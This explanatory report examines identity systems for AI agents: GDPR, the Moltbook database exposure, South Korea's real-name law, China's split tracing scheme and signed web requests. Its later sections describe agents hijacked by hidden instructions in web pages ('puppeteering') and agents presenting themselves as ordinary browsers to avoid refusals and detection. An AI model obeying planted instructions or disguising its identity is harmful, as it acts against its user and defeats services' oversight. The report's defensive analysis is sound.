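An agent's ID is often personal data, but this can differ from one company to the next. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any living person who is identified or identifiable, and it mentions online identifiers. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology. `k7f2` is clearly personal data for Hanna's deployer, which has her account, and for any company that holds the string next to her name. Its status is less clear for the hotel in Dublin if the hotel has only the string and a list of searches.

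In *Breyer v Germany* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question about IP addresses. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to government websites storing visitors' IP addresses. The websites needed information from internet providers to tell whose addresses they were. The court held that the addresses were personal data for the website operator if it had a legal way to identify the visitor using the provider's information, for example by going to the authorities after a cyberattack. They would not be personal data if identification was illegal or took disproportionate effort.

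An agent ID divides the information in the same way: the hotel holds the string and the deployer holds the person's name. Many ID schemes are meant to give a service a lawful way to find the person responsible, and the better they do this, the stronger the argument that the string is personal data for the service.

Under *EDPS v SRB* (2025), coded data aren't automatically personal for everyone who receives them. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had sent comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors to the consultants Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The Court of Justice held that the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no realistic way of identifying the writers. But the Board could identify them, so it had to tell them at the time of collection who would receive their data. By the same reasoning, Hanna's deployer should tell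 her which kinds of company will receive `k7f2`, even if some of those companies could never work out who she is.

Thees and colleagues argue that AI agents make identification more likely to count as "reasonably likely", because they can identify a person in minutes for a few dollars. This strengthens the case for treating an agent's ID as personal data. The argument is convincing for a year of records pooled under one ID, but much less so for a single hotel search under an ID that the assistant never uses again.

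In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. The EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers in February 2026 to reject the change, arguing that it went further than the court had. The proposal still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. If it passed as written, the hotel could more easily treat `k7f2` as outside the law, but the law would still cover a data broker that bought the records and could name her.

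Even when the string is personal data, the hotel may be allowed to keep it, but it needs a legal basis. Hanna can ask to see what the hotel holds about her. If the hotel can't tell who she is, though, it doesn't have to answer until she gives it enough information to find her records, which may mean telling it that `k7f2` is hers.

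## Who can trace an agent to its user?

The hotel in Dublin has only the string `k7f2` and a list of searches, so it would have to investigate to find Hanna. Her deployer can look her up in a database that matches each identifier to a customer's account, with a name, an email address and usually a payment card. Anyone who gets into that database can put names to the records that shops and hotels have filed under those identifiers.

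### Breaches, insiders and official demands

An outsider can break into the deployer's database or find it left open. An employee can look up a customer without a proper reason. A court or the police can order the deployer to hand over records, as the police do in Chan and colleagues' scam-call example.

A breach tends to expose every customer at once. An employee may look up only one or two people, which is harder to notice because many jobs routinely involve looking up accounts. In 2022 a US jury convicted a former Twitter manager of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had looked up the email address and phone number behind an anonymous account that criticised the Saudi royal family. Officials can demand one name or thousands, depending on what the law allows.

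Encrypting the records that link agent identifiers to user accounts helps protect them from a thief who copies the files without the key. It does little against an employee whose job includes reading the records, and it doesn't protect them from a court order, because the deployer can decrypt them. Deleting the links after a few months would help in all three cases, but a victim who complained later could not find out which user to pursue.

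### What the Moltbook database revealed

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. It became popular in January 2026, and its founder had AI write all the code. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the cloud security company Wiz describes how its researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code that the site sends to every browser. Such a key is harmless if the database limits what someone with the key can read. Moltbook hadn't set those limits, so anyone with the key could read and change the whole database without logging in.

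Moltbook's database linked agents to people, as a deployer's would. One table listed the agents and the secret token each used to log in. Another held personal information about more than 17,000 owners, including email addresses that Moltbook had meant to keep private. The database also held 4,060 private conversations between agents, some with plain-text keys to OpenAI accounts. It even included the email addresses of 29,631 people who had only signed up for early access to a future product.

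Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents, but its database showed only about 17,000 people behind them, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could register a million agents with a simple program, and Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Wiz concluded that the site was largely people operating fleets of bots.

Grouping agents by owner could reveal more about the owner than an email address does. Suppose a man runs one agent that posts about his trade under a name his customers know, and another that asks about treatment for alcoholism. Visitors see no connection between the two agents, but the database shows that they have the same owner.

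Wiz alerted Moltbook's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. Closing everything took four rounds of fixes, the last of them at one o'clock the next morning. After the first round, outsiders could no longer read the owners' table but could still rewrite posts, and more exposed tables kept turning up, including one called "identity_verifications". The researchers deleted what they had downloaded. They don't report whether anyone with worse intentions had got in before them. (Such a person could also have posted as any of the agents. As the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out, a token is in effect an agent's proof of identity.)

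Moltbook was a new site built in a hurry, so it is weak evidence of how well a bank or large deployer would protect such records. But Wiz traced the exposure to a single configuration setting, which no one could have expected an owner to check.

### South Korea's real-name rule

Much larger companies have lost records like these. South Korea for a time had a law that required websites to establish who their users were. From June 2007, 37 major websites and some government sites had to verify the identity of people who wanted to post, according to APC, an international network of digital rights groups. By 2012 the rule applied to every site with more than 100,000 visitors a day, according to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012). Verified users could still post under a nickname, but the authorities could ask the site who they were, much as they could with an agent's ID.

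*SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012) traces the law to a bipartisan push against libel, false rumours and abuse, after a series of celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments.

South Korea's rule requiring real names online seems to have done little to reduce abuse. Malicious comments fell by less than one percentage point, according to the usually quoted figure from the Korea Communications Commission. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the rule's effect from other changes, so the true effect may have been somewhat larger, or zero. The Next Web's *South Korea scraps law requiring use of real names online* (2012) reports that the country's Constitutional Court saw no evidence that the law had met its goals, and adds that people easily got around it.

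In July 2011, attackers stole the records of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld in South Korea, a country of 49 million people. The records included names, phone numbers and, in encrypted form, the resident registration numbers that Koreans keep for life. Many sites asked for these numbers at sign-up regardless of the real-name rule, but a site that has to verify everyone who posts can't easily stop asking for them.

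On 23 August 2012 the court's eight judges unanimously struck the rule down. According to CYRILLA's *Identity Verification System on Internet*, a summary in a database of digital rights cases, the judges accepted that restraining illegal acts was a legitimate aim, but held that the state could have used less restrictive means and that the rule was excessive given how many people it covered. They also found that it infringed freedom of expression and people's control over their own information. JURIST's *South Korea high court overturns real name requirement for posting online* (2012) adds that the court treated the rule as a prior restraint, a limit on speech that applies before anyone has said anything unlawful.

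The judges also thought the rule discouraged dissent because people feared punishment. *Welcoming the Constitutional Court’s Decision against Real Name Registration*, by the campaign group PSPD, highlights the court's finding that the rule had a chilling effect even on people who posted legitimate writings.

How far the Korean evidence applies to agents depends on what the agents do. A user whose agent posts or sends messages is in much the same position as a Korean commenter, and might keep quiet for the same reason. Someone whose agent buys a phone charger has less to fear, and their bank already knows who they are. The poor result on abuse is also weaker evidence about fraud, because a name may greatly help a victim recover money from a particular person even if it deters nobody.

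### How China's system splits the link

The Korean sites each held a user's name and account together, whereas the Chinese national scheme that He and colleagues describe keeps them at separate agencies. Their description is detailed and unusually frank, but the first author runs a company that co-developed the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it.

Suppose Chen, a shopkeeper in Hangzhou, wants an agent on his own computer to order stock, and his suppliers' websites demand proof that a verified person stands behind it. He sets it up like this:

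1. Chen opens an app from the State Information Center (SIC), an institution under China's economic planning agency. The app sends him to the online identity service of the Ministry of Public Security, which verifies his identity and checks his face.
2. The ministry sends SIC a confirmation that he is a real person, together with a reference number. The number is a pairwise pseudonym: it stays the same whenever Chen deals with SIC, while any other organisation would receive a different one. SIC doesn't receive his name.
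3. SIC gives Chen a digital identifier. He goes through the face check only once, however many agents he later runs.
4. Chen installs SIC's connector software. His agent creates a pair of keys, and SIC records the public key against his identifier.
5. SIC issues a credential which confirms that a verified person stands behind the agent, without naming him. China's internet registry, CNNIC, gives the agent its public address.

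The ministry's identity service is older than the agent system and lets people prove who they are online. Its rules, the Ministry of Public Security's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), took effect on 15 July 2025. If Chen registered his company instead of himself, SIC would check it against the state's register of organisations, which raises fewer privacy problems because most of that information is public.

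Suppose a supplier ships Chen's agent 40 cases of rice wine and the payment is fraudulent. The supplier complains, and its record of the order includes the agent's address. A legal authority orders SIC to hand over the reference number behind that address, then orders the ministry to match the number to a name. This identifies Chen without SIC learning the name or the ministry learning which agent was involved.

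| Who | Chen's name | His reference number | His agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Yes | Yes | No |
| SIC | No | Yes | All of them, as one person's |
| CNNIC | No | No | Their addresses only |
| A supplier | Only if he gives it | No | The one it deals with |
| Legal authority, after a trace | Yes | Yes | The one it traced |

### What does the split protect against?

It protects Chen best against the companies he deals with. A supplier can't sell or leak a name it never received, and a plaintiff who subpoenas every supplier gets only agents' addresses. Hanna has no such protection from her deployer, which knows who she is and what her assistant does.

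A breach or a dishonest employee at either agency would also reveal only half of the link between an agent and its user. A thief at the ministry would find names and reference numbers but no agents. SIC's records would look something like the Moltbook tables without the owners' names, though they would still group each owner's agents together.

To estimate how much this helps, suppose any such database has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If breaches at the two agencies are independent, the chance that both have one in that time is about 0.18², or 3%. Chen's reference number doesn't change, so a file stolen from one agency in 2028 would still match one stolen from the other in 2035.

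The 3% could be too high, because if different thieves broke into the two agencies, they would have to find each other and combine their files. It could also be too low, because an attacker who wants the names behind agents will target both agencies and might use the same method on each. Either way, splitting the data is safer than keeping it all in one database.

### What do its builders concede?

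He and colleagues concede that the split doesn't stop the state. Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both agencies, and no technical control would block an improper request. If the law allowed it, the authorities could match names to agents in bulk. The researchers call this the model's main limitation and accept that a cryptographic scheme, in which several parties must each contribute a key, would resist abuse better.

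Involving two separate agencies may be a weaker barrier to tracing than it seems. The Ministry of Public Security is China's police ministry, and law-enforcement authorities are among those allowed to trace an agent. In an ordinary criminal case, the investigators could therefore belong to the ministry that holds the names. They would need to compel only one outside agency, SIC, before asking their own ministry's service for the rest. He and colleagues rely on SIC and the ministry being separate organisations, which they are, but this doesn't address cases where the investigators work for the ministry.

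Chen wouldn't hear about a trace. Neither agency could notify him, because SIC doesn't know who he is and the ministry doesn't know that the number concerns an agent. Only the legal authority could notify him, but the system doesn't require it to. Lawful-access practice is similar in most countries, as He and colleagues point out. This still means that someone the authorities trace improperly may never find out, and so never complain.

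No one can audit a trace from start to finish. SIC may log which agent it received a request about, when, and on what authority, while the ministry logs which number it turned into a name. An auditor who combined the two logs would link agents to names, which the system is meant to keep separate. But each agency could publish how many requests it received each month without revealing anybody, and a large gap between the totals would be a reason to ask questions.

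Chen also has limited privacy from SIC itself. Because all his agents share one reference number, SIC can see that the agent ordering rice wine, the one answering customers and the one looking for a divorce lawyer belong to the same person. He et al. describe this profile as "one compelled disclosure away from a name". Giving each agent a separate number would prevent this, but would make it harder to trace several agents or to revoke all of one person's agents together.

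The authorities can use that revocation power to cut off every agent Chen runs without first finding out who he is. SIC may revoke credentials only when an authorised government agency formally asks, although it is technically able to do so alone. According to He and colleagues, nobody has settled which agencies may ask, whether a ban would cancel existing credentials or only prevent new ones, how a person could appeal, or whether the public would see any figures. If Chen's shop depends on agents for its ordering, being cut off could hurt him more than being identified.

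He and colleagues themselves draw the hostile conclusion from these points, that the system amounts to "state legibility of the agent economy" and protects privacy from businesses but not from the state. They reply that linking an agent is voluntary, companies never see a name, and no agency can trace anyone on its own.

They also offer a test for when such a system is acceptable. The people who use agents should have more to fear from companies than from the state, and courts must credibly restrain whoever does the tracing. Where the courts don't, their advice is "do not deploy escrow here". They decline to say whether China passes, saying this needs a legal analysis outside their expertise. The system is probably useful for a shopkeeper who wants to keep a platform from learning about his business, but a journalist whose agent contacts sources would be relying on the institutions she is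 most likely to need protection from.

### Did it launch?

He and colleagues reported that the system was working in internal tests and would open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. By early December there was no public sign that it had opened, and they had not released the follow-up version of their paper with results. The launch may have been delayed or happened without publicity.

They had promised to report how many agents people linked, how much misuse they saw and how often the authorities traced someone. Some figures would be given only as ranges because the exact numbers are government data. They also warned against reading too much into a low number of traces, which might mean that the system deters abuse or just that few people use it.

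Several other Chinese schemes are easy to confuse with this one. On 26 June 2026, China's market regulator published seven national standards for connecting agents made by different companies. They cover agents' identity codes, identity management, and how agents describe themselves, find each other and use tools. Zhao (2026) says in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, that the standards will establish unified authentication and traceability throughout. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* says that officials see weak traceability as one of the problems to solve and that the seven texts are guidance documents.

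*给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (Wang and Xia, 2026) reports that organisers of a conference in Beijing handed out the first identity codes in July, more than 2,000 of them for agents in key industries. None of these reports describes a split between two agencies, and a code that makes an agent traceable does not show that its owner has the protections Chen would have.

Two more systems appeared in October. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) describes a platform from CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud that identifies agents by internet domain names, certificates and a public log of registrations. Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* reports that CAICT, a government research institute, opened a trial of its own agent-identity network. CNNIC takes part in both the Alibaba platform and the system that He and colleagues describe, so readers could easily mistake one launch for the other.

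### Estonia's ID numbers and the US intelligence agencies

In June 2026, Estonia announced a plan that addresses a different worry, which is how much AI assistants can do in their users' names. Estonia's 1.3 million residents already use digital IDs to see a doctor, sign documents and even marry. An assistant that helps with any of this has to log in as its user, and can then do everything the user can. *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Kristen Michal, wants assistants to have their own ID numbers so that people needn't hand over "all of their rights, services, and data".

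If Hanna lived in Tallinn, she could use an ID for her assistant to let it renew a prescription without also letting it read her tax returns, which would improve her privacy. But Michal also wants agents' authorisations to be auditable, which requires a record of what each agent did. If the agent's ID number links directly to Hanna's own, the state would have a fuller list of her errands than it had when she ran them herself. Who may read that list and how long it is kept will matter more to her than the number itself.

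Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence agencies, called for digital IDs for AI agents in August 2026, saying the government had no unified way to establish an agent's identity across agencies. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) compares such an ID to a digital birth certificate. Cossa is concerned with agents that handle government data and with what each may see, and the proposal would not require a shopping assistant to carry an ID.

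| Scheme | Agents it covers | Legal force | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's split system | Those that people and companies run on their own devices or cloud servers | Voluntary, though services can insist | Tested internally, no public sign of a launch |
| China's June standards | Agents from different makers that work together | Guidance | Published, with over 2,000 codes issued by July |
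| Estonia's ID numbers | Assistants that act for people | None yet | A plan |
| US intelligence agencies' identity service | Those on government systems | Internal to government | Officials planned pilots for the fall |

### How does a voluntary ID become compulsory?

Linking an agent to its user can become mandatory in practice without a new law. He and colleagues stress that nobody in China has to link an agent to themselves, but note that the pressure to do so grows with the number of services that demand it. If one of Chen's ten suppliers asks for a credential, he can buy from the other nine. If nine ask, the system is still formally voluntary, but he can refuse only by relying on the one supplier left. Each supplier may have a sensible reason for asking, such as a bad experience with fraud, and none of them has to consider what happens when all the others do the same.

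Governments can also turn guidance into law. Ma (2026) reports in an investor's newsletter, *Beijing Signal · 29 June 2026 · The Agent’s Architecture*, that the identity-code part of the June standards is due to become mandatory later. The report is secondhand and gives no date, but it fits with Chinese policy. A government document from May, translated in *chinas first policy framework for ai* (2026), includes a plan to explore a registration platform where people could look up an agent's developer and compliance certificates. According to Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, the June standards are meant to create a unified identity framework for all AI agents.

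South Korea's real-name rule expanded in a similar way and then shrank. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012) dates real-name registration to 2004, three years before the main law. That law first covered 37 large sites, then every site above the threshold. After the Constitutional Court struck it down, most sites had to stop collecting ID numbers, but mobile phone companies still required them, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2013* (2013). In 2022 the same court allowed compulsory identity checks on the message boards of public institutions, in a five-to-four decision according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

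An ID scheme can be rolled back, so a voluntary ID need not lead to a universal one. But the Korean reversal took five years and required a court willing to overrule the legislature. It also came too late for the people whose records attackers had stolen the year before.

The purposes of tracing can widen even if the ID stays voluntary. According to He and colleagues, such powers usually spread from serious crime to administrative offences, civil disputes and eventually routine surveillance. Once the system exists, each extra trace costs very little. New powers could also reach old records. If suppliers keep their logs for ten years, a law passed in 2031 could expose what Chen's agent did in 2027, when he had good reason to think only a fraud investigation would reveal it.

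He and colleagues recommend an independent overseer with real enforcement powers, tracing powers that expire unless lawmakers renew them, and published statistics. Expiry dates are probably the most useful of these for keeping tracing powers from gradually widening, because someone has to argue for the powers again. They do less about old logs unless the logs also expire.

Tracing can also cross borders. For example, one country's authorities might ask another country to name the person behind an agent that criticised their president. He et al. argue that countries whose courts restrain the police should refuse such requests from countries whose courts don't, unless a request meets the receiving country's standards. They predict that agent identity systems will split between these two groups of countries. Countries have no agreements yet to recognise each other's agent IDs, so nobody can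 test this prediction.

### What about the victims?

The risks described so far all come from being able to trace people, but someone who has lost their savings to another person's agent would object that it can't be traced. He et al. argue that a system in which nobody can ever trace an agent makes its users immune from accountability. They point out that countries have already settled the matter for banking, where international rules against money laundering have ended anonymous accounts. On this view, the only open question is how to restrain whoever does the tracing.

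The comparison with banking works well for agents that move money, but less well for agents that talk. Most democracies let people publish leaflets or write letters without registering first, and accept that this sometimes protects liars.

Even where a tracing system exists, a victim may be unable to use it. In the Chinese design, the rice-wine supplier can't find out who Chen is and has to persuade an authority to act. An authority with limited time may decline to do so over a few cases of wine. He and colleagues defend this as a deliberate choice, because any private way of identifying people would also help the prying companies that the system is supposed to keep out. Everyone who links an agent therefore bears the risk of misuse, while only victims whose cases an official takes up get the benefit, and even they may not get it if the trace leads to a straw principal.

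For many victims, a new tracing database would add little. Hanna's bank can already identify her if her assistant's payment goes wrong, and the assistant's deployer can identify her if it pesters a restaurant. Existing records leave a gap for self-hosted agents like the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh. The Chinese system targets such agents, since it assumes that people run them on their own machines. But even if GitHub had demanded a credential, Shambaugh would have had to go to the authorities to find out who ran the agent.

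## Can an agent act under someone else's ID?

Tracing an agent's ID leads to the right person only if the agent that did the harm was theirs. Suppose the hotel in Dublin receives forty fake bookings, all under `k7f2`, the identifier of Hanna's assistant. Hanna may have ordered them, but someone could also have copied the string, stolen the matching key, borrowed her account or tricked her assistant into making them. Checking the signature on every booking would expose a copied string, but the bookings would pass in all the other cases.

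| What goes wrong | Best defence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the ID on its way to the service | An encrypted connection and the author's signature | Very little |
| Someone forges an ID in a known deployer's name | The deployer's signature, which the service checks against a published key | Lookalike names, such as a domain that differs by one letter |
| Someone copies a genuine ID to another agent | A fresh signature on each request | Reuse of an intercepted request until it expires |
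| Someone steals the key too | Hardware that never releases the key, and fast revocation | Whatever the thief does before anyone notices |
| The owner lends the ID | Limits on what one ID can buy or do | The loan looks like normal use |
| A straw principal fronts for someone else | Careful identity checks and a cap on agents per person | A willing or frightened person passes the checks |
| Someone hijacks the agent through what it reads | Limits on serious actions, and fresh confirmation from the user | The signature stays valid |

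### Names that anyone can copy

Most agents on the web identify themselves with a User-Agent, a line of text in each request that names the software, but any program can send any name. DataDome, which sells bot protection, counted 16.4 million requests in February 2026 that falsely used the name of Meta's crawler, Meta-externalagent. Another 7.9 million falsely used ChatGPT-User, the name under which ChatGPT fetches pages for its users. These were well under 1% of the traffic, since DataDome recorded 7.9 billion AI agent requests across January and February. PerplexityBot was the most often faked name relative to its traffic, with nearly 2.4% of the requests under that name being fake.

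DataDome also sent requests under borrowed agent names to about 700,000 popular websites, and most returned the page as usual. This is harmless if anyone may read the page, but not if the site gives trusted agents something it refuses to unknown visitors.

Attackers disguise their bots by using the names of real AI agents and crawlers. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an online marketplace that received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent in one October week. All of them were failed sign-in attempts by attackers testing stolen passwords in bulk. The security company Cequence counted only about two-thirds as many genuine agent visits across five industries that week. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* reports more than six million requests from bots posing as AI crawlers to look for passwords and other private files. These companies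 sell defences against bots, so they have a reason to publicise the problem.

### How signed web requests work

A signature replaces the copyable name with something only the holder of a key can produce. The general method, HTTP Message Signatures, is an internet standard known as RFC 9421. A group called Web Bot Auth, at the body that writes such standards, is adapting it for bots and agents. Its draft, by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, works like this:

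1. The deployer publishes its public key in a directory at a fixed web address.
2. When an agent requests a page, its software signs a few items, including the website's domain, the directory's address and an expiry time.
3. The website fetches the key from the directory, or uses a copy it has stored.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can allow, slow down or block requests linked to that directory.

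An impostor can give the directory's address but can't produce the signature.

The basic version ties the signature to the website's domain but not to the page or the contents of the request. Someone who intercepts a signed request to the railway company could therefore change one ticket to forty, and the signature would remain valid until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. An agent can also sign the page address and a fingerprint of the contents, which would be sensible for a purchase, but the draft doesn't require it.

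A valid signature proves that someone with a key from that directory signed those items. It doesn't prove that the agent is harmless, that its user approved the request, or even who runs it. A deployer may use one key for all its customers, so the website learns which deployer sent the request but not which instance or user. The draft advises against keys tied to individual people because websites could use them for tracking. The instance ID that Chan and colleagues proposed would need an extra signed field.

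Adoption of request signing is growing. At the end of 2025, only one of the 30 agents in the survey by Staufer and colleagues signed its requests. According to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*, the group adopted the draft in September 2026, Cloudflare checks signatures for the sites it serves, and a growing number of major crawlers sign their requests. Akamai, which also delivers websites for other companies, checks signatures too and lets its customers decide what to do with verified bots. The draft is not yet a standard, and most web requests still have no signature, so a website can't infer anything about the sender from a missing one.

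### Stolen keys, lent IDs and straw principals

Anyone who steals the signing key can sign any request with it. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a stolen key directly. The deployer can only remove the key from the directory and wait for each website's stored copy to expire, which takes up to a day in the draft's example. If the deployer uses one key for everyone, the thief can pose as any customer's assistant until then. A separate key for each instance would limit the damage to one user, but websites could then use the keys to recognise each user's assistant.

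A person can lend an ID without handing over its key. If a ticket site bans Hanna's friend, Hanna can ask her own assistant to buy a ticket, then give it to her friend. Chan and colleagues compare this to adults buying alcohol for minors. They expect some people to refuse to lend their IDs because a borrower could damage the ID's record, but they see no good way to prevent people from passing on what they bought. A limit of four tickets per ID would at least contain the problem, because it applies no matter who the tickets are for.

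Straw principals lend their IDs for money. He et al. assume that China's system will create a black market in verified identities, as they say every real-name scheme has. One face check covers any number of agents, so a scammer who pays someone £100 to pass it and runs 500 agents under their name pays only 20p per agent. Requiring a new face check for each agent would raise that price, but it would also burden honest users who run several agents.

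The State Information Center might notice a pensioner with 500 agents, because it can see which agents have the same owner. Giving each agent a separate reference number to stop the Center from profiling owners would make straw principals harder to spot.

When the police trace one of those agents, they reach only the person who passed the check. They then have to find the scammer by ordinary means, such as following the £100.

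### When an attacker hijacks the agent

Suppose Hanna's assistant reads a page of hotel reviews that contains hidden instructions, and follows them instead of hers. It still runs on the deployer's computers and signs with its own key. The ID is genuine and belongs to this instance, so a hotel that checks it will find nothing wrong. A hijacked assistant can therefore be harder to detect than a stolen key, which may be used from an unfamiliar computer.

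Otsuka and colleagues call this "puppeteering" and argue that today's identity systems cannot detect when control has passed to someone else. For example, malicious content steered the AP2-style shopping agent despite its signed mandates.

Most attempts to hijack an assistant through web pages seem to fail. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) cites two scans that found tens of thousands of web pages with instructions for AI readers. The instructions were mostly crude, and the models that researchers tested mostly ignored them. But assistants read so many pages that even rare successes could add up. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant reads 200 pages a day, that one page in 100,000 contains hostile instructions, and that the assistant obeys them one time in a hundred. Its chance of being hijacked on any given day is 200 × 0.00001 × 0.01, or one in 50,000.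 If ten million people each used such an assistant, about 200 assistants would be hijacked every day.

The best defences limit what the agent can do. The spending caps and confirmations that Loosemore recommends also work against a hijacked agent, as long as Hanna sees the confirmation request on a screen the assistant can't alter. She will probably say no if the hotel asks her to approve forty rooms, but she might not notice if the request is for a single room at a slightly worse hotel.

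An instance ID is more useful afterwards, because the deployer can use it to find the log that clears Hanna, if they kept that log.

### Which sub-agent did it?

Suppose Hanna's assistant starts five sub-agents to plan a holiday and gives them all its own signing key. One of them books the same room nine times. The hotel can trace the bookings to Hanna's assistant, but the signatures don't reveal which sub-agent made them, because a signature depends only on the key and the message.

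The hotel may not care, since Hanna is responsible for all five. But if the deployer revokes the key to stop the bookings, it also stops a sub-agent that is halfway through buying her flights. The problem is worse when several companies' agents share a credential, because the signatures don't show whose agent acted and each company can blame the others. Logs may not show this either. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into how their agents communicate with each other.

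Separate keys would solve most of this. The assistant could give each sub-agent its own key and sign a statement of what that sub-agent may do. If a sub-agent started another agent, it could pass on only some of its own permissions. A service could then follow the signed statements back to Hanna. Otsuka and colleagues find that existing login standards handle one such step well, but no widely deployed format lets a service check a longer chain. In China's system, sub-agents that share their parent's connector software automatically inherit its link to the owner, which is convenient but results in several agents using one key.

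### Agents that show no ID

Many agents don't identify themselves as agents. The 2026 paper *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* found that six of 18 AI systems fetched pages under the names of ordinary browsers.

A large telephone company discovered another such agent on its website in September 2026, according to Pogorelec. The traffic began the day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent, and grew within three weeks from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in to customers' accounts, passed multi-factor checks, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts while presenting itself as a desktop browser. The company recognized it by how quickly it adopted a browser update. Customers took about two weeks to install the new version, but about 98% of this traffic had it within 48 hours, as if one operator had updated all the browsers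 together. The activity looked automated but not malicious, so the company let it continue and monitored it.

An agent inside Hanna's own browser would be harder to find because it isn't part of a fleet. A service may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as when Hanna clicks for herself. The agent acts under someone else's ID because it uses her login, and the service will record that she placed the order. Loosemore therefore recommends treating a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, but not as proof that a person took the action.

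Estimates of agent traffic may miss these agents too, because bot detectors count only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known pattern (Fortune, 2026). *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) offers a framework for recognising agents by fingerprinting them at several technical layers. If it works well, services could catch more hidden agents, but they could also use the fingerprints to recognise a particular user's agent without asking for an ID.

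Agents also have a reason to pose as browsers, because websites refuse browsers less often. Chen and colleagues sent the 10,000 most popular websites pairs of requests that differed only in the name they gave. The websites refused 21% of requests under the name ChatGPT-User and 0.5% under the name of the Firefox browser. Verification also reduced refusals. Anthropic's page fetcher, which websites can verify by its network address, received 77% of the pages that had been refused to an unverified request using the same name. If the same share held for ChatGPT-User, verification would reduce its refusals to about 5%, which is still about ten times the rate for Firefox.

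### Can CAPTCHAs still push agents towards IDs?

Requiring an ID from visitors who fail a CAPTCHA works only if people pass and agents fail. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that software was already getting better at the puzzles. Many websites had switched to judging visitors by their behaviour, such as how they move the mouse, but AI systems might learn to imitate that.

Puzzles meant to stop agents look like a weaker defense in 2026, because agents now complete long tasks in ordinary browsers and a puzzle hard enough to stop the best of them would probably stop many people too. An agent in Hanna's browser can also leave the puzzle for her to solve, much as she might read out a login code for it.

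Chan and colleagues also suggested letting agents with IDs skip CAPTCHAs, and this part of the proposal has held up better. It can work even if agents can solve CAPTCHAs, as long as solving them costs something. If each one costs an agent 0.2p, a shopper's assistant that meets three a day would pay 0.6p, while someone trying a million stolen passwords would pay £2,000. CAPTCHAs could therefore still discourage bulk abuse, but they give an ordinary assistant very little reason to identify itself.

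Better treatment would probably do more than harder puzzles to encourage developers to identify their agents honestly. A fifth of popular websites block an agent that gives its name but admit the same agent when it presents itself as a browser, which puts honest developers at a disadvantage. Websites could reverse this by giving verified agents faster access or higher spending limits.

### When the ID points to the wrong person

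The more services rely on IDs, the worse it is to have an impostor. Chan and colleagues warn that an innocent user may lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system failed. There seems to be no documented case yet of someone being punished for what an impostor did under their agent's ID, but a simple calculation shows how easily it could happen.

Suppose a website receives 100,000 requests in the name of one crawler and 2.4% are fake, as with PerplexityBot. Suppose also that half the fakes attack the site, while one in a thousand genuine requests causes harm because of a fault. The site then receives 1,200 harmful requests from impostors and about 98 from the real crawler. Although the name is correct on 97.6% of all requests, a website that blamed the crawler's owner for every harmful one would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

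Signatures would remove nearly all of those fakes, but theft and hijacking can have the same effect on a smaller scale. If one assistant in 10,000 is hijacked and used for fraud each year, and one user in 10,000 commits fraud through their own assistant, half the fraudulent assistants belong to innocent people, even though every signature is valid.

He and colleagues argue that nobody can frame an innocent person in their system, because an action counts against a person only if it was signed with their agent's key. This protects well against forgery, but it doesn't help the owner of a hijacked agent, whose actions are signed with the owner's valid key. It also doesn't help someone whose identity a criminal used to pass the face check, and who may be the registered owner of agents they have never heard of.

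An agent's behaviour can reveal that its ID is misleading, but it can also make a legitimate agent look suspicious. The visits to the marketplace's sign-in page were plainly abuse, whatever name they were made under. Shopping is harder to judge. PPC Land, reporting on a study by HUMAN Security, describes legitimate shopping agents as mechanically indistinguishable from the automated attacks that security teams have learned to block.

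Fast revocation is one safeguard that would make false accusations less likely and less damaging, because it gives a thief less time to act in Hanna's name. If services check the credential at each call, as in China's system, revocation takes effect much sooner than if they wait a day for stored keys to expire. Services could also subscribe to alerts. Otsuka and colleagues describe a protocol that notifies subscribers as soon as an issuer withdraws a credential.

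Revoking an ID doesn't correct old records. Chan and colleagues want everyone who can see an ID to be able to see that it has been compromised. A notice of this would be more useful if it said when the problem began. If Hanna's deployer announces that `k7f2` has been unreliable since Wednesday at noon, the hotel can keep the room she booked on Monday and question the forty rooms booked on Thursday. The notice also needs to reach any service that has already blocklisted `k7f2`, and Web Bot Auth has no channel for this.

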